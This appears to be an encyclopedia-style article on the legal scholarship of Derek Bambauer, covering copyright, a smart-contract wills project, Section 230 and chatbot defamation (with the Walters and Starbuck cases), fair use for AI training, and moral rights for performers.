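Bambauer moved to the University of Arizona in 2012, where he taught copyright and patent law and helped found a clinic for intellectual property and entrepreneurship. His article "Exposed" (2014) proposed using copyright against people who share intimate images without the subject's consent.

Copyright is attractive because it lets an owner put pressure on a website that could ignore a complaint about privacy. Section 230, a 1996 statute, generally shields online services from liability for information provided by others, except in intellectual property claims. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a site that wants protection from copyright suits must remove infringing material when the owner complains.

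But copyright normally belongs to whoever took the picture. Copyright therefore helps someone who took a self-portrait, but if a former partner took the picture, the partner probably owns the rights. Protecting everyone would mean changing copyright law to give the person in the picture a say.

Rebecca Tushnet, another intellectual property scholar, objected to this use of copyright in a response titled "How Many Wrongs Make a Copyright?" There is good reason to hesitate, since copyright exists to encourage creative work and the injury here is to someone's privacy and dignity. In *The Hacker's Aegis*, Bambauer and Day had accused software companies of using intellectual property law for ends unrelated to its purpose, and "Exposed" does something similar, though for a much better cause. Bambauer returned to the subject in 2015 in an essay with Jane Bambauer, "Cyber-Exploitation and Distributed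 Enforcement".

### Algorithms and wills

Bambauer was giving talks on algorithms and decision-making by 2016. In "Worse Than Human?" (2022), he and Michael Risch, a law professor, studied when consumers prefer to have an algorithm, rather than a person, make a decision.

In more technical research on the subject, he ran a project on "smart contract wills" with Saumya Debray, Clayton Morrison and Mihai Surdeanu, for which the National Science Foundation awarded $748,328. A smart contract is a program that carries out the terms of an agreement automatically. Wills are difficult to turn into smart contracts because people write them in ordinary language and cannot explain what they meant once the wills take effect. By then, the law and the family may also have changed.

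The group's 2022 paper, with Alice Saebom Kwak as first author, dealt with part of this problem. It used natural language inference, a standard task in which a program judges whether one text follows from another. For each example, the program had to combine a statement from a will, the relevant law and the circumstances when the person died. Suppose a will leaves a house to the writer's husband, but the couple later divorce and state law cancels gifts to former spouses. The gift is no longer valid, even though the wording of the will hasn't changed.

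The researchers built a dataset of such problems, with longer texts than those in existing datasets, and trained eight neural models on it. The paper appeared in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, so the models belong to an earlier generation of the technology.

In 2023 the group published a paper on why such a model was so hard to transfer from one American state to another. Each state has its own law of wills, so a system that works in only one would need substantial extra work before lawyers elsewhere could use it. Another paper, in 2024, used "prompt chaining", which gives a language model a task as a series of smaller instructions. The program first classified the text and then extracted the information from it.

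## Generative AI and the move to Florida, 2023–2026

Bambauer left Arizona in 2023 for the University of Florida, where he teaches cybersecurity, patent law and a survey of intellectual property. According to his CV, he became an academic affiliate of the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that applies economic analysis to regulation, in 2025. Soon after ChatGPT's release, he began writing about generative AI, programs that produce text, images or sound on request. He approached the subject through a statute he had already been defending.

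### What Section 230 protects

Section 230 forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from another "information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible, in whole or in part, for creating or developing the information. If someone libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can therefore sue the author but not Meta. Under *Zeran v. AOL*, a 1997 federal appeals ruling that other courts followed, the company is protected even if it knew about the libel and left it up. A company that helped to create the libel is not protected.

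The first Trump administration wanted to narrow Section 230, and Bambauer argued against weakening it in essays for the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute. "How Section 230 reform endangers free speech" appeared in July 2020 and "Trump's Section 230 reform is repudiation in disguise" that October. In another essay, published in January 2021, he considered what would come after a reform.

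### One false answer, four origins

In *Authorbots* (2023), Bambauer and Mihai Surdeanu, the Arizona computer scientist who also worked on the wills project, argue that Section 230 covers much more than most commentators assumed. Those commentators thought chatbots fell outside the statute because they write their own answers. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers cited the essay in its 2024 report.

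Suppose a user asks a chatbot about Ruth Calder, an imaginary dentist, and gets the false answer that she lost her licence for defrauding insurers. Bambauer and Surdeanu argue that her chances in a lawsuit against the chatbot's company depend on where the answer came from.

If nothing in the training data, the text the model learned from, connects Calder with fraud, the answer is a hallucination. The chatbot then probably counts as an information content provider, at least in part, and Section 230 does not apply.

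Or perhaps an old forum post accused Calder of cheating insurers, and the model reworded the accusation. Most courts have treated summarising and restating as ordinary publishing work, so the company probably keeps its immunity as long as the meaning stays the same. Calder would have to sue whoever wrote the post.

If the answer repeats the post almost word for word, the company's position is even stronger. In theory the model could have produced the same words independently, and a strict court might then treat the model as their creator. But Calder could hardly prove that, because ChatGPT keeps no record of which sources went into an answer. Bambauer and Surdeanu see a possible benefit, since a company that finds the post in its data can defend itself in court and also delete the post so that the libel does not recur.

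The hardest situation is when a chatbot gives a harmless answer to a neutral question about Calder, but the user then asks why she lost her licence and the chatbot answers as if she had. Bambauer and Surdeanu knew of no precedent with similar facts. Courts usually ask whether a service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. A judge might decide that the chatbot did, or might see it as a neutral tool and hold only the user responsible. Users could then lose a defamation suit if they passed the answer on without taking reasonable care to check it. Much depends on how often chatbots libel people when asked neutral questions about them, which Bambauer and Surdeanu did not measure.

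People working for OpenAI choose what goes into the training data and grade the model's answers, and Bambauer and Surdeanu concede that this "might well place OpenAI outside Section 230's safe harbors." The concession could undermine most of the analysis above, but they do not return to it when they work through the four situations. If a court agreed with it, the company could lose its immunity even for an answer that only reworded or copied the forum post.

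### Fault without a mind

Even where there is no immunity, Bambauer and Surdeanu doubt that someone like Calder could win. American defamation law requires a private person to show at least negligence and a public figure to show "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Bambauer and Surdeanu think a plaintiff is unlikely to prove either, since "measuring mental state is impossible when there is no mind". They add that damages would not deter false statements, because any program that makes errors will eventually produce one about somebody.

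This is the least convincing part of the essay. Calder would be suing a company, whose employees have minds and decide how to test the model, what to warn users about and how to handle complaints. A court can judge whether they took reasonable care without examining the chatbot's state of mind. Bambauer's software liability proposals with Melanie Teplinsky, from later the same year, rely on this kind of judgement. Jane Bambauer wrote a paper for the same symposium on what it means for a language model to breach a duty of care, and *Large Language Negligence* (Patja, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2023) records the three contributors discussing both papers.

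The policy argument for immunity is simpler. Congress wanted companies to develop interactive services without fear of ruinous lawsuits, and Bambauer and Surdeanu think a new technology needs that protection most at the beginning. They also considered the risk of harm low, because few people took ChatGPT's answers seriously in 2023.

Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a Republican congressman, disagreed that year. He said, as quoted in Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, that the statute protects a service only if it had no part in creating the content, so it would not help when "ChatGPT creates content". Bambauer and Surdeanu agree with him about hallucinations. They differ with him over whether rewording somebody else's claim counts as creating content, which his remark does not settle.

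The law professor Eugene Volokh objected, also in 2023, that immunity would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone". That goes too far if the answer came from a forum post, because Calder can still sue the post's author if she can identify them. The objection is stronger against Bambauer and Surdeanu's position on hallucinations. They deny the company immunity there, but Calder still has no remedy if nobody can ever prove negligence.

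### What the courts have done

Mark Walters, a gun rights radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia after ChatGPT summarised a real lawsuit for a journalist and falsely said it accused him of embezzlement. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes his suit as apparently the first defamation case over a chatbot's output. Walters lost in May 2025. Tedone's *AI one year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us* (2026) sets out the judge's three independent grounds, none of which involved Section 230: a reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown fault, and he had not shown damage.

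On fault, the court reached the result Bambauer and Surdeanu had predicted, but for a different reason. Judge Tracie Cason looked at what OpenAI had done. According to the ABA Journal, she cited the company's warnings to users and expert evidence that it led the industry in reducing errors, and held that a publisher isn't negligent just because it knows it can make mistakes. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman (2025) points out that she refused to make a company liable for every hallucination, but he worries that arguing over industry standards will make later cases expensive.

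A company that ignores complaints is in a weaker position, and the conservative activist Robby Starbuck says Google ignored his. He first complained publicly in December 2023 and wrote to Google's lawyers twice in the summer of 2025. His suit lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools produced between August and October 2025, including accusations of rape and an invented criminal record. Google does not contend that the statements are true.

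In July 2026 the Delaware judge refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). At this stage Starbuck only had to show that he could conceivably win. Google argued that he had not properly alleged damage, publication to other people or actual malice. It did not list Section 230 among its grounds, and it accepted for the purposes of the motion that AI output can be defamatory. Without Section 230, the case may depend on what Google's staff knew, which under *Zeran* would make no difference if Section 230 applied.

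Starbuck also alleges that a person who approached him in 2025 believed, because of a Google tool, that he had taken part in the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. If that is true, at least some people now take chatbots' answers more seriously than *Authorbots* assumed.

Starbuck also alleges that the AI admitted to a bias that Google had engineered against people like him. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Adams would not rule out, before seeing any evidence, that the tool could review its own programming. Bambauer and Surdeanu's warning against treating software as a person is useful here because a chatbot's account of its own design is more output from the same program that Starbuck accuses of making things up.

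German law has no Section 230, and in June 2026 a Munich court went further by treating Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, as Google's own words, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*. The summaries had confused two publishers with other companies and linked them to scams. According to Techdirt's *liability* page, none of the sources Google linked to made that connection. Bambauer and Surdeanu would also deny immunity in a situation close to this one.

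Immunity may also be less useful to American companies than it was in 2023, because its great advantage is that it can end a lawsuit early. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states held that Meta could not immediately appeal a trial judge's denial of Section 230 protection. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026) argues that services will now have to fight long and costly cases before they can appeal. An AI company that invoked the statute in those courts would face the same problem, although the dispute was not about a chatbot.

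### Views on AI's abilities and dangers

*Authorbots* opens with several pages on what ChatGPT is, including Bambauer's most sweeping statements about AI. Bambauer and Surdeanu describe the program as autocomplete "on steroids" that predicts likely words and cannot reason or form concepts. "People reason; GPTs regurgitate," they write. They suggest that ChatGPT did well on bar exam questions because its training data contained old exams and preparation material.

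This claim no longer holds for later systems. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, describes how an AI system proved a long-open conjecture in quantum computing theory. The proof-checking program Lean has certified the proof, and human experts have gone through it and understood it. Memorising old exam papers can't explain this result, because no earlier proof existed. The result doesn't affect the essay's separate claim that ChatGPT was not conscious.

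Bambauer and Surdeanu also called fears about AI "premature at best and counterproductive hysteria at worst". They meant fears that ChatGPT was sentient, could write code to escape onto other computers, would upend online advertising, or would corrupt children. They blamed these fears on science fiction, excitable journalism and the human habit of seeing minds in things. They also recalled that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had predicted in 1970 that a machine would match an average human within eight years.

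Some of those fears deserved this treatment, but the essay also includes a different kind of worry. It quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who wants to halt AI development, on what would follow if someone built "a too-powerful AI". His claim is about future machines, so describing ChatGPT in 2023 cannot answer it. Bambauer and Surdeanu partly acknowledge this by calling the risks of powerful AI "possible, albeit unlikely" and saying that the harms are overblown "at least at present". But much of their confidence depended on the claim that such programs cannot reason, so their dismissal now needs another argument.

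Bambauer does not seem to have supplied one, and no title on his 2025 CV suggests a return to the subject. His opinion of the technology has risen, however. In 2023 he and Surdeanu saw it as a tool for "crude rough drafts". Two years later he called AI perhaps the most important information technology since the printing press and worried that copyright law would hold it back.

### Training and fair use

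That comparison comes from *The US Copyright Office is wrong about artificial intelligence* (2025), an opinion piece Bambauer wrote for The Hill with Thinh Nguyen, who directs a clinic for entrepreneurs at Florida. They argue that the fair use defence should allow companies to copy protected works to train AI models.

They mainly compare AI training to search engines. Google copies web pages to build its index, courts have allowed it, and Google could not exist otherwise. Training also involves copying that the public never sees, and its purpose is to extract vocabulary, facts and ideas. If a model later produces a replica of a book, the owner can still sue. Paying for everything would mean negotiating over at least hundreds of millions of works. Each author would get very little, yet the total would be more than start-ups could afford, which would leave the field to the largest companies.

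In the piece, Bambauer and Nguyen misstate the report they attack, saying the Copyright Office concluded that training on copyrighted material is not fair use. In *Generative AI Training*, the US Copyright Office (2025) concluded that some training will qualify as fair use and some will not. It expected that training on a large and varied collection would often be "transformative", meaning that it gives the material a new purpose, which counts in favour of fair use. But it said that fair use does not cover copying on a vast scale to make commercial products that compete with the originals, especially if the company obtained the works illegally.

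Two federal judges in California had ruled on the question the week before the piece appeared. William Alsup held that training Anthropic's models on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Vince Chhabria found for Meta because the authors suing it had brought too little evidence of harm. He warned that such training will often be illegal, since a model can flood the market with competing works.

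Both decisions support Bambauer and Nguyen's conclusion more than their reasoning. Bambauer and Nguyen compare a model with a person who learns from "an authorized copy". This comparison doesn't support a company that used pirated copies. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, with final approval in July 2026 (The Rio Times, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*). Bambauer and Nguyen's reassurance that authors can keep selling copies also doesn't address Chhabria's concern that AI-written substitutes would reduce those sales.

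The search analogy also has limits. In September 2026 a federal appeals court held that ROSS Intelligence had no fair use defence for training a legal search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, its competitor. The ruling means that building a search engine is not enough by itself to make the copying fair. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so whether training generative AI is fair use is still an open question.

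### Performers and moral rights

*AI, Artists, and Anti-Moral Rights*, an essay by Bambauer and Robert Woods, who teaches at Arizona, came out in January 2026. It begins with "Heart on My Sleeve," a song that drew more than 11 million plays in April 2023. A producer known as Ghostwriter had used AI to imitate the voices of Drake and The Weeknd, and their record company got the song taken down. But Bambauer had given talks on "Anti-Moral Rights" in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and most of the essay's evidence comes from older disputes about films.

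Moral rights protect a creator's reputation rather than income. They include the right to receive credit, to refuse credit for other people's work, and to stop others from distorting one's own. Bambauer and Woods see them as central to bills such as the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people's voices and likenesses against near-perfect digital replicas. They expect these bills to fail, because the United States has rejected moral rights almost every time it has considered them.

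Their evidence is strong. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, requires moral rights, but after the United States joined in 1989, Congress granted them only for a narrow class of fine art. American negotiators then kept them out of the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. In 1988 Congress required distributors to label altered versions of certain classic films, including colourised ones, but it repealed the requirement four years later. In 2005 it protected technology that lets families skip objectionable scenes at home, which infuriated directors.

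Bambauer and Woods find the same attitude in the rules on who counts as an author. When an employee creates something on the job, American law treats the employer, rather than the employee, as its author. Courts are also reluctant to recognise several authors of one work. Jefri Aalmuhammed wrote some of the dialogue for the film *Malcolm X*, but an appeals court denied him a share of authorship after searching for a single "master mind". The court pointed to the director, Spike Lee, who was not legally an author either because he had made the film for Warner Brothers.

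The judges feared that films would become impossible to sell if every contributor had a claim. Bambauer and Woods respond that in Britain and France, the company can own the copyright while the creators keep their moral rights.

Bambauer and Woods's prediction about the AI bills is less convincing than their history. The NO FAKES Act protects voices and faces, and 38 American states already give people some control over the use of their name, image or likeness. Bambauer and Woods reply that these state laws now serve mainly to protect income. That may be so, but it suggests that Congress could pass a similar law to protect income, whatever its view of moral rights.

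They therefore advise performers to drop the language of natural rights and argue that credit gives people a reason to create. They say there is evidence that some musicians would give up part of their economic rights in return for guaranteed credit. They also recommend suing under federal trademark law, which forbids sellers from misleading the public about who made or approved a product. If the courts resist, a small amendment to that law should be easier to get than a new copyright.

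The essay also describes an obstacle in trademark law. In *Dastar* (2003), the Supreme Court let a company sell re-edited television footage under its own name without crediting Fox, the original producer, whose copyright had lapsed. Ghostwriter did the reverse, presenting his own work in other people's voices. A singer who wants to disown an imitation therefore has a better claim than a screenwriter who wants credit for a script. But if the imitation's maker openly labelled it as AI, even the singer would struggle to argue that anyone was misled.
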